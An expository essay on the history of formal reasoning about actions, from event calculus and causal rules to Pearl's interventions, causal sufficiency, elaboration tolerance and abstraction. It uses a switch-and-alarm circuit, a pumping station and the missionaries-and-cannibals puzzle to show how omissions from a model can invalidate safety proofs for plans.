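| Formalism | How closing sw1 turns on the light | Why the alarm stays silent without a rule for it |
|---|---|---|
| Event calculus | an event that initiates sw1 also initiates the light if sw2 is closed | no event in the history initiates the alarm |
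| PMON | a causal rule changes the light and exempts it from inertia | no rule exempts the alarm from inertia |
| C+ | a causal law gives the light a cause for being on | the modeller has declared the alarm inertial |

C+ is the most explicit of these about inertia. Every fact in the next state must have a cause, and declaring a fluent inertial lets its old value cause its new one. If the modeller neither declares the alarm inertial nor writes another law for it, there is no next state, which she would probably notice. However, the declaration takes only a word or so, and she can write it without looking at the wiring.

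### Forgetting a rule

Suppose a modeller using McCain and Turner's method includes all four fluents of the full circuit but forgets the rule light ⇒ alarm, which says that the light triggers the alarm. Consider the state in which both switches are closed, the light is on and the alarm is silent. The unchanged facts are "sw2 closed" and "alarm silent". Adding "sw1 closed" yields "light on", which completes the state. The test therefore accepts the state, and the safety proof succeeds. The alarm's old value counts as sufficient justification for its new one, and the program cannot distinguish a forgotten rule from a real absence of influence.

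Thielscher's method can detect some omissions because the modeller describes each dependency twice, once as a constraint and once as a pair of fluents. If she writes light ⊃ alarm but leaves (light, alarm) off the list, closing sw1 leads to a state that violates the constraint, and no relationship can repair it. The program then reports that nobody can close sw1, which should make her suspicious. If she forgets the constraint, there is no conflict and the alarm stays silent. Listing the pair doesn't help then, because the program uses the list only to select among relationships derived from constraints.

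The same is true of the reduced model. A modeller who suspected that sw1 might affect the alarm could list (sw1, alarm), but without a constraint connecting them, the program would generate no relationship and the proof would still succeed.

Herzig and Varzinczak, in *An assessment of actions with indeterminate and indirect effects*, argue that the main approaches relating fluents to other fluents all fail when an action's effects are both indirect and uncertain. They propose a dependence relation that also mentions the action and allows a fluent to change without forcing it to. With such a relation, a modeller who suspects that toggling sw1 affects the alarm could state that it might. Both outcomes would then be possible, and the safety proof would fail, as it did with Schubert's weaker closure axiom.

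But she would still have to suspect the connection. Causal rules let a program follow a chain of any length from sw1 to the alarm if someone has supplied every link. If a link is missing, the fluent keeps its old value and the program gives no warning. The obvious way to look for missing links is to operate the switch and see what else changes. Judea Pearl's work on interventions made this idea precise.

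## 1993 to 2026: actions as interventions and the assumption of causal sufficiency

If we find the light on, we can conclude that both switches are closed, but not if we lit the bulb ourselves with a spare battery. In the 1990s Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a kind of model that represents this difference between seeing and doing and also predicts the indirect effects of actions. People often fit such models to past records, and the predictions then depend on an assumption about unrecorded causes.

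### Structural causal models

Pearl (1999), in *Reasoning with Cause and Effect*, defines a causal model, now usually called a structural causal model, as a triple (U, V, F):

- U is a set of background variables, whose values come from outside the model.
- V is a set of endogenous variables, whose values the model determines.
- F contains one function for each variable in V.

Each function has the form

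vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the variable's "parents", the other variables in V that directly determine it, and uᵢ for the background variables that do so. The equals sign works in one direction only, with the right side determining the left. For the full circuit the functions are

sw1 = u₁

sw2 = u₂

light = sw1 ∧ sw2

alarm = light ∨ alarm₀

The background variables u₁ and u₂ are the positions in which somebody left the switches, and alarm₀ records whether the alarm was already sounding.

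An intervention sets a variable from outside, replacing the mechanism that normally determines it. To compute the effect of do(X = x), we replace the function for X with X = x, keep the other equations and solve again. For do(sw1 = closed), the first line becomes "sw1 = true". If sw2 was closed and the alarm was silent before the intervention, sw2 is still closed in the solution, the light is on and the alarm is sounding.

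The spare battery corresponds to do(light = on), which replaces the third line. The switches stay where they were and the alarm sounds. If we only observe that the light is on, we keep all four lines and work backwards to u₁ and u₂. Minimal change failed in the circuit because it allowed this backward reasoning in a prediction. With the equations, we can still reason backwards for diagnosis, but not through a mechanism that the intervention has replaced.

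### Editing mechanisms instead of facts

Pearl describes actions as "local surgeries". Tipping the first domino in a row disturbs only the mechanism that kept it upright. The same physics still governs the other dominoes, so anyone who understands it can infer that they will fall. A STRIPS operator edits facts, so the modeller must list every fact that changes. In a causal model, she names only the direct effect, because each variable has exactly one mechanism and the program can find the one to replace.

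He offers this as a way to predict ramifications and doesn't name the frame problem, but the same procedure covers much of it. The second switch stays closed because nobody replaced its function and u₂ kept its value. Pearl calls the background variables "carriers of persistence information". By default, therefore, mechanisms and background conditions stay the same, and the light has no inertia of its own that could conflict with the constraint.

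The modeller may not have to supply the direction of each dependency. In 1953 the economist Herbert Simon proposed a procedure for working out which variable each equation determines. In the circuit, one equation has sw1 as its only endogenous variable, and another has only sw2. Those equations must determine the switches, so the remaining equation, light ≡ sw1 ∧ sw2, determines the light. But this works only if the modeller already knows that the switch positions are set from outside. Direction can also depend on the situation. In Pearl's example, a train's engine turns the wheels when the train goes uphill, but the wheels turn the engine when it goes downhill.

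Some of the older difficulties come back once a plan has several steps. The model above describes one moment, so the modeller needs a copy of each variable for each time, with functions such as

alarmₜ₊₁ = lightₜ₊₁ ∨ alarmₜ

In the reduced model, the function would be alarmₜ₊₁ = alarmₜ, which is Reiter's successor state axiom in another notation. Omitting a parent from a function has the same result as omitting an effect from an action.

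The brief flash that sets off the alarm is a problem too. In that circuit, closing sw1 activates a relay that opens sw2, and the functions are

relay = sw1 ∧ sw3

sw2 = u₂ ∧ ¬relay

With sw3 closed, do(sw1 = closed) has one solution, in which the relay is active, sw2 is open, the light is off and the alarm is silent. Pearl's procedure finds the state the mechanisms settle into, so it misses the flash, as minimal change did.

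### "Do" and "Caused"

Peter Grünwald found the meaning of Lin's predicate Caused unclear and replaced it with Do, a predicate borrowed from Pearl. Erik Sandewall, who ran the 1998 online debate, made the same complaint about Do, asking who is doing something when a tossed coin lands heads and we write Do(Heads, true).

Grünwald admitted in *Ramifications and sufficient causes* that the answer was nobody, and he suggested that "Set" or "Intervention" might be a better name. Philosophers have since settled on much the same answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention is a causal process that comes from outside the system in a suitable way, and it need not involve people.

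Vladimir Lifschitz defended Lin with an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which gravity causes a table to press on the rug even though gravity is not an event and nobody intervenes. Grünwald agreed that a notion of cause restricted to interventions is too narrow, but he thought it sufficient for most of the examples in the field. He also granted that the two predicates are formally almost the same and may be equivalent, though nobody had proven this.

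One of his own rules makes the gain in clarity look small. It states that if the light has been put on, then the switch has been put in the "on" position:

Do(light, true) ⊃ Do(switch, true)

Under Pearl's definition, do(light = on) does not change the switch. Grünwald's rule is reasonable if "put on the light" describes what people do in a room, but then Do no longer marks the variable whose mechanism the intervention replaced. Pearl's definition also lets a modeller test whether sw1 affects the alarm, by setting sw1 and listening for the alarm.

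### Learning effects from records

Often nobody can run the test, and the modeller has only records of a system in ordinary use. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines worked out when such records are enough in their 1993 book *Causation, Prediction, and Search*. A central condition is causal sufficiency, the assumption that no common cause of two modelled variables has been left out. (A common cause that never varies in the population does no harm.)

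If the model has no loops and its background variables are independent of one another, the probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

To predict the effect of do(X = x), we delete the factor for X and set X to x in the others. The remaining factors come from the records. An omitted common cause of two endogenous variables invalidates this method because it makes their background variables depend on each other. Recent philosophy also relies heavily on this kind of independence. In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, Papineau (2025) explains the success of causal inference by recursive structures of laws whose outside factors are independent.

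Suppose a model has only two variables, X and a harm H, with an arrow from X to H. Setting X to x deletes the factor for X and leaves P(H | X = x). Under causal sufficiency, the frequency of harm observed when X = x is therefore also the frequency to expect when someone sets X to x.

### A limit that seems to be met

Consider a pumping station with an invented record of 1,000 nights. The operator can hear when the pressure in the pipes is high, which happens on half the nights. She usually runs an extra pump when it is high and leaves the pump off when it is normal, with one exception in ten either way. The pipes leak on half of the high-pressure nights and on a tenth of the others, whatever the pump is doing. Writing U = 1 for high pressure and X = 1 for a running pump, the full record would be:

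| Pressure | Pump | Nights | Nights with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| high (U = 1) | on | 450 | 225 |
| high (U = 1) | off | 50 | 25 |
| normal (U = 0) | on | 50 | 5 |
| normal (U = 0) | off | 450 | 45 |

The station's log records only the pump's state and the leaks. An engineer wants to replace the operator with a controller that always keeps the pump off, and the specification allows a leak probability of at most 0.2. The log shows 70 leaks in 500 nights with the pump off, a rate of 0.14, compared with 0.46 with the pump on. If the pump's state and the leaks have no common cause, the controller meets the limit.

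Its true leak rate is 0.30. The two calculations differ only in how much weight they give to high pressure:

P(H | X = 0) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14

P(H | do(X = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30

The pressure was high on only one in ten of the nights when the operator left the pump off, because she was reacting to the noise. The controller keeps the pump off every night, and the pressure is high on half of them.

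More nights in the log would not reveal the mistake. A model with no hidden pressure, in which the pump itself raises the risk of a leak from 0.14 to 0.46, also fits the log perfectly, and in that model the controller would be safe. A trial in which a coin toss decided each night whether the pump ran could distinguish the two models. If hidden pressure causes the leaks, they would occur on about 30 per cent of nights whether or not the pump ran, instead of 46 per cent with the pump and 14 per cent without it.

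### Three things a model can leave out

The pressure is an omitted common cause, which causal sufficiency rules out. Two other omissions can make a safety proof fail even when causal sufficiency holds.

One of them concerns the way in which somebody carries out an action. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, sets out the philosopher James Woodward's conditions for an ideal intervention on X with respect to Y. Slightly simplified, they are that

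- the intervention overrides all the other causes of X;
- it affects Y only through X;
- it has no common cause with Y.

Suppose the controller stops the pump by cutting a circuit that also powers a cooling fan, and the heat makes leaks more likely. This breaks the middle condition. People call such an intervention "fat-handed" because it directly affects more than the variable it targets. The prediction for do(X = 0) may be correct, but the controller never performs do(X = 0), because cutting the circuit also stops the fan, for which the model has no variable.

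Epidemiologists have argued over a similar case. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman pointed out in 2008 that exercise and dieting can both reduce obesity but affect mortality differently, since each also affects mortality in ways other than reducing obesity. They concluded that interventions on obesity are not well defined and that policy research should study diet and exercise instead. Dong replies that these other effects may entirely explain the difference in mortality, so obesity could still have a definite effect. If researchers had data on the direct effect of exercise, they might be able to subtract it to find the effect of obesity.

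That reply is a good one for someone studying what obesity does to the body. It matters less for a planner, which carries out a particular action and must account for all the effects of that action, by every route. The condition that an intervention affects Y "only through X" also covers routes through variables that nobody has modelled, so inspecting the model can't establish that the condition holds. A trial can help if it stops the pump the same way the controller will.

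The model can still omit a consequence of the plan. Suppose the extra pump also waters a greenhouse, and the plants die if the pump stays off. The engineer has by now added the pressure to the model, so every prediction about pressure, pump and leaks is right. The plants influence none of these, so no function in the model would take them as an input, and adding or deleting them changes no other variable under any intervention. Causal sufficiency also holds, since the plants are not a common cause of anything. The plan therefore kills the plants even though the model correctly predicts every variable it contains.

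| Omitted variable | Predictions for the modelled variables | Would a randomised trial expose the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure, a common cause | wrong | yes |
| Fan, which the action also stops | right for an ideal intervention, wrong for the real action | yes, if the trial uses the real action |
| Plants, a consequence | right | only if somebody looks in the greenhouse |

A safety proof therefore needs the premise that the model contains every variable in which harm could appear. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines had no reason to include this premise, because they wanted correct predictions about a chosen set of variables, and the plants are irrelevant to those predictions.

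The reduced model of the alarm circuit fails in a different way. It includes the harm, and it satisfies causal sufficiency as long as nobody tends to operate the two switches together. In that case sw1 and the alarm have no common cause, because the bulb lies between them and sw2 affects only the alarm's side. The proof still fails because the alarm's function leaves out sw1, and causal sufficiency doesn't guarantee that a model includes every arrow between its variables.

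Records of the real circuit or a trial of the switch could reveal that arrow, but only if sw2 was closed at the time. If the electrician did all her testing with sw2 open, the alarm would have stayed silent every time, and even a flawless experiment would have supported the false function.

### Interventions without a single effect

Setting a variable to a value may not determine what happens next, even when there is no confounding and the intervention has no side effects. The standard example is total cholesterol, which Spirtes and Scheines discussed in 2004. Its two main components are low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which protects against it. Dong imagines a trial in which patients with a medium total are 20 per cent less likely to develop heart disease than patients with a high total. The trial doesn't show that lowering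 the total reduces the risk, because a medium total can consist of medium amounts of both components or of a lot of LDL and little HDL.

As an invented example, suppose that ten more units of LDL raise the risk of heart disease by one percentage point and ten more units of HDL lower it by two. Reducing total cholesterol from 200 to 180 then lowers the risk by two points if the whole reduction is in LDL, but raises it by four if it is all in HDL. Both changes satisfy do(total = 180), so the risk under do(total = 180) has no single value.

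Statistical adjustment doesn't solve this problem, because holding HDL fixed while changing total cholesterol amounts to intervening on LDL instead. Pearl noticed a similar problem in resistor networks, where "increase this current" is not a usable instruction because there are many minimal ways to do it, each with different ramifications. He thought everyday knowledge is less entangled, which is why people can say "raise taxes" or "press the button" and be understood.

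Dong doesn't recommend always using the finest variables, since coarse ones are easier to measure and support more general claims. He also distinguishes the cholesterol case from effects that vary with context, as when a drug relieves one person's headache but not another's. Closing sw1 is like the headache case, because its effect on the alarm is definite once we know the position of sw2. A modeller can therefore fix the problem by recording sw2 or keeping it in one position. In the cholesterol case, she has to choose different variables or show that the plan is safe for every mixture of LDL and HDL that the action could produce.

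### Bounds that allow for hidden causes

People who work with observational data have an answer to the pumping station. They can stop assuming causal sufficiency and calculate the range of effects that the log permits. The log shows that on 7 per cent of all nights the pump was off and there was a leak. On the 50 per cent of nights when the pump was on, nobody knows what would have happened with it off. At one extreme none of those nights would have had a leak, and at the other extreme all of them would. This gives

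P(H, X = 0) ≤ P(H | do(X = 0)) ≤ P(H, X = 0) + P(X = 1)

or 0.07 ≤ P(H | do(X = 0)) ≤ 0.57. The true value of 0.30 lies inside, and because the upper end exceeds 0.2, a program that required the whole range to meet the limit would refuse to certify the controller.

The range is wide because the operator ran the pump so often. A factor that influences the pump but has no other connection with leaks can narrow the range. Suppose a supervisor asks the operator to leave the pump off on randomly chosen nights, and she complies on 95 per cent of them, with the exceptions spread evenly over high and normal pressure. On the chosen nights, the probability that the pump is off and a leak occurs is 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285. Whether a leak would have occurred with the pump off is unknown for only the remaining 5 per cent. The range is therefore 0.285 to 0.335, so the controller would break the limit. In 1994,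 Alexander Balke and Pearl published a method that uses linear programming to find the tightest range in problems of this kind, such as clinical trials in which some patients don't take their assigned drug.

These bounds hold for any hidden common cause because the derivation makes no assumption about U. But they apply only to do(X = 0) and to the harm recorded in the log. If the controller also stops the fan, its actual leak rate may lie outside the bounds. The bounds also contain no information about the greenhouse.

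### When a simpler causal model is accurate

Another response accepts that every model omits things and tries to define when the omissions are harmless. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern did this for causal models in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2019), much as people who verify software had done for transition systems. They start with a detailed model M_L, a simpler model M_H and a function τ that translates each detailed state into a simple one. The function τ also determines which simple intervention, if any, corresponds to a detailed one. M_H is then an abstraction of M_L if two routes always lead to the same place:

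τ(result of the intervention in M_L) = result of the translated intervention in M_H

We can intervene in the detailed model and translate the outcome, or translate first and intervene in the simple model. Both orders must give the same result for every setting of the background variables and every intervention on an agreed list. An earlier definition by Paul Rubenstein and colleagues compared only probabilities, and Beckers and Halpern objected that a convenient choice of distribution could hide real differences between the models. Checking every background setting suits a safety proof better because a dangerous setting may be rare.

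A model that replaces LDL and HDL with total cholesterol fails this test. Setting LDL to 130 and HDL to 50 translates into do(total = 180), and so does setting LDL to 100 and HDL to 80. The detailed model can predict a heart attack in one case and none in the other, but the simple model must predict the same outcome in both.

The reduced model of the circuit fails too, if τ keeps sw1 and the alarm and drops the rest. With sw2 closed, closing sw1 starts the alarm in the full circuit but not in the reduced model. A small change repairs it. The modeller adds a background variable, "armed", which is true when somebody has left sw2 closed, and writes

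alarm = (sw1 ∧ armed) ∨ alarm₀

This model agrees with the full circuit about every intervention on sw1, even though it has no bulb and no second switch that anyone can operate. But it cannot represent opening sw2, so if that intervention is also allowed, the model still predicts the alarm when the alarm would stay silent. Whether an omission is harmless therefore depends on what people or other machines might do to the parts the modeller left out.

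Running the test requires the detailed model, or at least enough knowledge of it to compare the two routes. The test also covers only the variables that τ keeps. Suppose τ keeps both switches and the light but drops the alarm. Nothing in the circuit depends on the alarm, so the two routes agree for every intervention, and the simpler model is an exact abstraction of the full one. It correctly predicts that closing sw1 turns on the light, but it has no variable for the alarm, so it cannot predict the noise that the neighbours complain about.

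## 1988 to 2010: elaboration tolerance, or whether conclusions survive new facts

When an electrician finds a second switch in a building, or a neighbour installs an alarm, the modeller has to add it to a model that somebody has already used to prove plans safe. John McCarthy called such a change an elaboration, and from 1988 onwards he argued that a formalism for common sense should make elaborations easy. This raises the question of whether the old proofs still hold after the change.

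### Facts that nobody can choose in advance

Textbooks on formal modelling advise readers to first decide which phenomena to take into account, by choosing a sample space in statistics or predicates in logic. McCarthy (1988), in *Notes on Elaboration Tolerance and Reifying Contexts*, thought this advice inadequate for artificial intelligence, because programs will have to make the choice themselves and an unexpected event can make something relevant that the modeller had discarded. One of his examples is a program that plans air travel using only the airlines' published schedules and prices. An experienced travel agent who read that a summit was about to start in Moscow might route a customer through another city, but the program cannot represent the summit.

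McCarthy (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance*, calls a formalism elaboration tolerant to the extent that people can conveniently modify facts expressed in it to account for new phenomena or changed circumstances. English does well by this standard, at least among people who share a lot of background knowledge, because a speaker can usually just add a sentence. McCarthy wanted logic to work the same way, and he tested formalisms on variants of an old puzzle.

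### Missionaries and cannibals

Three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river in a boat that holds at most two people. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals will eat them. In planning terms, the goal is to have everyone on the far bank, and the safety specification is that the cannibals never outnumber the missionaries in any place where there are missionaries.

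Saul Amarel represented each state by three digits, which give the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle starts at 331 and ends at 000, and the usual solution takes eleven crossings:

331 → 310 → 321 → 300 → 311 → 110 → 221 → 020 → 031 → 010 → 021 → 000

Two cannibals cross first, and one of them then brings the boat back. Of the 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations of digits, 20 satisfy the safety specification. Writing a program to search them is a student exercise.

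However, the three digits cannot represent an oar, a bridge or a particular missionary. Amarel's representation also calculates the number of missionaries on the far bank as 3 − m, where m is the number on the starting bank. McCarthy points out that this uses a law of conservation of missionaries, which is not stated in the puzzle. In one of his variants, three missionaries alone with a cannibal can convert him. If they do, there are four missionaries, so 3 − m is wrong and so is any safety check that uses it.

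The situation calculus is more flexible because its notation doesn't fix the set of situations. In McCarthy's version, one axiom limits the boat to two people. Leaving out the arguments for the banks and the situation, it is

crossable(group) ⊃ 0 < |group| < 3

Suppose that one of the missionaries is Jesus, who can walk on water beside the boat. The modeller could replace the axiom with

crossable(group) ⊃ 0 < |group \ {Jesus}| < 3

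McCarthy calls this "education by brain surgery", because it alters an existing sentence and works only for somebody who knows exactly how that sentence is written. He would rather add a sentence, and suggests one stating that any group that can cross can also cross with Jesus:

crossable(group) ⊃ crossable(group ∪ {Jesus})

But if the original limit stays in place, the two sentences have the unwanted implication that no two ordinary people can cross together. If they could, they could also cross with Jesus, which would make a group of three and break the limit. Adding a sentence can relax a rule only if the rule already allows for exceptions.

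McCarthy's axiom about the effect of crossing allows for exceptions, since it applies only to crossings that are not abnormal. Suppose there is one oar on each bank, and two people need both oars to cross but one person needs only one. The modeller adds a sentence stating that a crossing is abnormal if the boat carries more people than oars. Amarel's plan then fails at its first step, because two cannibals can't leave with a single oar. The plan works again if one cannibal first crosses to fetch the other oar.

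A bridge is also easy to add. If two people can cross it at once, any number can get over the river. Amarel's plan still works, since nobody has to use the bridge, but a proof that four missionaries and four cannibals can't cross is no longer valid. Such a proof uses a condition φ that is true at the start and false whenever everyone has crossed. It then shows that every action either keeps φ true or leads to disaster:

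φ(s) ⊃ bad(result(a, s)) ∨ φ(result(a, s))

Here a stands for any action, so the proof has to cover each new way of crossing. The induction in the reduced model is similar, with "the alarm is off" as φ, so a new action could invalidate it too.

Even the safety of Amarel's plan depends on who can use the bridge. In the original puzzle, people move only when the planner moves them. If the cannibals could walk over the bridge whenever they liked, one of them could cross to the far bank when it held two missionaries and two cannibals, and the missionaries there would be outnumbered.

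### Kinds of elaboration

McCarthy lists fifteen kinds of elaboration. Six of them matter particularly for proofs about plans, if we count added preconditions and added effects separately:

| Elaboration | Example from the puzzle | Premise that it can make false |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant objects and actions | people can exchange hats | none |
| Added precondition | rowing requires oars | every planned action is possible |
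| Added effect | rowing twice makes a person too tired to row again | the list of effects is complete |
| Fixed property that becomes a fluent | a cannibal becomes a missionary | the property can't change |
| Action divided into parts | the boat suffers damage halfway across | only the states before and after an action matter |
| Event other than an action | a cannibal alone in the boat steals it | only the planner changes anything |

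McCarthy writes that the ability to accept new preconditions is a criterion for good solutions to the qualification problem, and that accepting new effects "relates similarly to the ramification problem". STRIPS does badly by that criterion because a new dependency can require changes to many operators. Lin's causal rules do better because the modeller can write "the light causes the alarm to sound" once and rerun the compiler.

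McCarthy notes, though, that several formalisms accept new preconditions and effects as long as the modeller adds them before the nonmonotonic reasoning. If she adds the rule about the alarm after the compiler has produced the successor state axioms, the rule may contradict them.

People can also misjudge what a small elaboration does. McCarthy wrote that with a boat for three, four missionaries and four cannibals can cross but five of each can't. Joohyung Lee later showed that five of each can. In the theft variant, every step of Amarel's plan is still possible, but the plan may fail. A cannibal is alone in the boat four times, so if the chance of theft is 1/10 each time, independently, the plan succeeds with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

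### How many variants researchers handled

McCarthy did not know how to write a situation calculus formalization that tolerated even most of the elaborations on his list. In *Beyond Minimizing Change*, Costello (1997) compared nonmonotonic treatments of change by the kinds of fact a modeller could add, rather than by the number of puzzle variants they handled. He showed that almost all of them let the modeller add effects and drop preconditions.

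Costello also studied the default that actions have as few preconditions as possible, so an action that ever changes a property changes it as often as possible. This lets the modeller add both effects and preconditions, but it conflicts with inertia. The default seems attractive for a safety check, though only for effects the modeller has mentioned. Once she mentions that toggling sw1 can start the alarm, the default favours predicting that it will.

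In *Missionaries and Cannibals in the Causal Calculator*, Lifschitz (2000) used a program that reasons with causal laws to implement ten of the variants, by the count in Gustafsson and Kvarnström's *Elaboration Tolerance through Object-Orientation* (2003). According to *Causal Laws and Multi-Valued Fluents*, Lifschitz argued that describing actions by attributes helps. For example, the modeller can state separately who performs an action, instead of including that person in the action's name.

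Gustafsson and Kvarnström modelled all 19 variants then on McCarthy's list. They used TAL-C, a logic with explicit time points, and borrowed classes and inheritance from object-oriented programming. To represent a boat that holds three, they defined a subclass of boats whose capacity rule replaces the inherited one. They could do this by adding sentences because each inherited rule applies only if no subclass has overridden it.

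None of the variants required removing or changing anything in the original description of the domain. Each did require rewriting the list of people, places and starting positions, so changing three missionaries to four did not test elaboration tolerance. The program found plans for 17 variants. The other two have no solution, but the program couldn't prove this because it has to be given the length of the plan in advance.

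Some variants also needed new search rules. In the original puzzle, the program could save time by requiring that some group of people change size at every step. When there is an oar on each bank, somebody has to spend a step picking up the second one, which leaves every group the same size, so the old rule would exclude every solution.

These results show that modellers can add many kinds of fact without starting again, but not that the list of facts is complete. TAL-C also assumes that a fluent changes only for reasons the modeller has given, unless she has exempted it from persistence.

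### Why conclusions must be open to withdrawal

Classical logic is monotonic, so if somebody adds an axiom that closing sw1 starts the alarm, the axioms of the reduced model still imply that the alarm stays silent. The enlarged set of axioms is contradictory, but a program that searched only for a proof of safety would still find one.

A tolerant formalism must instead drop the old conclusion. McCarthy therefore considers nonmonotonic reasoning, such as circumscription, a requirement for elaboration tolerance. The original story should support Amarel's plan, but only until a sentence about oars is added. Costello likewise writes that new information should often change a theory's consequences rather than just add to them. A safety proof that relies on nonmonotonic defaults is therefore guaranteed only for the facts the modeller had listed at the time.

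She also needs to keep those facts in a form she can update. Costello suggested a version of the puzzle in which the boat holds one person fewer than the number of missionaries. With three missionaries, the boat holds two, so this version has the same logical consequences as one that simply specifies a boat for two. With four missionaries and four cannibals, the boat in Costello's version holds three and everyone can cross, but a boat for two makes the puzzle unsolvable. Two models can therefore have the same consequences and still give different answers when the same fact changes. Someone who keeps only the proven conclusions may not be able to tell which answer is right.

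### Withdrawing one law

Sometimes the modeller learns that a law in the model was wrong. In *On Action Theory Change*, Varzinczak (2010) describes an agent that buys coffee from a machine. The agent believes that buying always provides a hot drink, that it doesn't prevent other people from using the machine, and that a token is enough to buy one. Then the machine runs out of cups and the coffee spills. On another occasion, the machine breaks down just after the previous customer has bought a coffee, an indirect effect the agent had never considered. Finally, a blackout prevents the agent from buying anything, even with a token.

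Varzinczak represents an action by arrows from each state to its possible results. To withdraw the law that having a token is enough to buy, he deletes the arrows for buying from some state in which the agent has a token. To withdraw the law that buying provides a hot drink, he adds an arrow for buying that leads to a state in which the agent has no hot drink. He chooses this state so that unrelated laws remain true. Buying uses up the token, for instance, so the new arrow can't lead to a state where the agent still has it.

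Deleting arrows makes no new state reachable, so a proof that no sequence of actions leads to a bad state still holds. Deleting them can still invalidate a proof that a plan reaches its goal. Adding arrows can make new states reachable, so somebody has to check the safety proof again.

In the reduced model, the modeller needs to withdraw the law that toggling sw1 never starts the alarm. Varzinczak's method makes the smallest possible change, which is to add one arrow, either from "sw1 open, alarm silent" to "sw1 closed, alarm sounding" or from "sw1 closed, alarm silent" to "sw1 open, alarm sounding". Either arrow makes the general law false, and the method returns both revisions. A program that kept only the revision about opening the switch could still prove that the robot's plan is safe, because the robot closes the switch. To avoid this, the modeller can withdraw the more specific law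 that closing sw1 never starts the alarm.

Varzinczak proves his algorithms correct for modular theories, building on earlier work with Andreas Herzig. Roughly, a theory is modular if its laws about actions don't imply any restriction on the possible states beyond the state constraints. Suppose one engineer writes that nobody can toggle sw1 while the alarm is sounding, and another writes that it is always possible to toggle sw1. Together these laws imply that the alarm never sounds, which neither engineer meant to claim and which would be a very bad reason to certify a plan. Varzinczak states that one can make any action theory modular with at most one computation over the theory's whole development.

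### Four additions to the reduced model

Suppose an engineer has proven two things about the robot's plan in the reduced model, that the alarm never sounds and that sw1 ends up closed. The modeller then makes one of the following additions and derives the successor state axioms again:

| Addition | Does "the alarm never sounds" survive? | Does "sw1 ends up closed" survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Toggling sw1 leaves a scratch on it | yes | yes |
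| Nobody can toggle sw1 while its cover is shut, and the cover is shut | yes | no |
| Closing sw1 turns on a bulb, which starts the alarm | no | yes |
| A neighbour may press the alarm's test button at any time | no | yes |

The scratch is a new fluent, but no precondition, effect or causal rule depends on it, so the axioms for sw1 and the alarm don't change. The hats in McCarthy's puzzle are similar, and he requires that any reasoning that establishes a plan without them remain valid when somebody mentions them. The hats would become relevant if we added, for example, that the largest cannibal won't eat the smallest missionary if he is wearing the largest missionary's hat. Likewise, if the owner of the switch minds scratches, the plan causes a harm that the old specification doesn't cover.

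The cover prevents the robot from carrying out its only step, so the switch stays open and the alarm stays silent. If the cover had been open, both conclusions would have survived. In general, if nothing but the plan changes the world, a plan that stops early passes only through states it would have passed through anyway. This holds only if the robot stops at the failed step instead of skipping it. In the full circuit, for example, opening sw2 and then closing sw1 is safe, but if sw2 is stuck and the robot skips that step, closing sw1 sets off the alarm.

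With the bulb, the alarm's successor state axiom becomes

alarm(do(a, s)) ≡ (a = toggle ∧ ¬sw1(s)) ∨ alarm(s)

The one-line proof relied on alarm(do(a, s)) ≡ alarm(s), which is no longer an axiom. The robot still closes sw1, because the bulb does not affect the switch. The rule that the bulb starts the alarm invalidates the proof. Adding the bulb without that rule would have left the proof valid, as adding the scratch did.

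With the neighbour present, the robot's actions are no longer the only events. McCarthy notes that his simple notation result(a, s) doesn't allow for events other than actions, so he uses a separate predicate for events that occur in a situation. If the neighbour presses the test button, the alarm starts but sw1 doesn't move, so the robot still reaches its goal. If she could operate sw1 instead, the robot might miss its goal, because she might close the switch before the robot toggled it, and the robot would then open it again. The alarm would stay silent because the model still doesn't connect it to the switch.

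### When an engineer can reuse the old proof

The reduced model supports a proof that the alarm never sounds under any sequence of actions. An engineer can reuse that proof in an enlarged model if three conditions are true:

- the fluents in the proof have the same starting values;
- the successor state axioms for those fluents are unchanged when the modeller derives them again from all the old and new effects;
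- those axioms cover everything that can happen, including outside events.

The enlarged model then contains every premise of the old proof, so the same steps lead to the same conclusion. A new precondition doesn't invalidate that conclusion, because it only reduces the number of possible sequences.

A safety proof about one particular plan also requires that outside events not change the fluents in the proof and that the robot stop if it can't perform a step. To reuse a proof that the plan reaches its goal, the engineer must also show that each step is still possible when the robot reaches it.

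These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the modeller adds a bulb that can start the alarm, but nothing in the model can turn the bulb on. The alarm's axiom changes, so the engineer has to write a new proof, even though the alarm still never sounds.

Reusing proofs matters more as models get larger. In one of McCarthy's variants, two groups cross the river at places too far apart for them to interact. He wants the combined theory to be a conservative extension of the theory for each group, which means it implies nothing new about that group alone. The combined proof should then be only slightly longer than the two separate proofs together. The modeller still has to know that the groups can't interact.

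A program can check the three conditions by comparing the old model with the new one, but it can't check whether the new model is complete. If the modeller adds the bulb but forgets the rule that the bulb starts the alarm, the program will still let the engineer reuse the old proof.

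## 1974 to 2026: abstractions that keep safety proofs valid and abstractions that do not

Adding a fact to a model or removing one can invalidate a safety proof. Engineers remove facts on purpose because a detailed model often has more states than a program can search. Planning researchers simplify a problem to find a plan faster, and can check the plan against the details afterwards. Researchers who verify programs and circuits simplify so that a proof about the simplified model is also valid for the detailed one. Leaving out the second switch is therefore harmless in planning if somebody puts it back before the robot moves, but it is an error in verification.

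### Simplifying to find plans faster

*Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (Sacerdoti, 1974) describes ABSTRIPS, a modified version of STRIPS. The program gives each precondition a number for how critical it is and at first ignores those below a threshold. Once it has a plan, it lowers the threshold and inserts the steps the plan now needs. The method implicitly assumes that the ignored preconditions are independent of one another. According to *An analysis of ABSTRIPS*, the method can make the planner perform worse when they are not.

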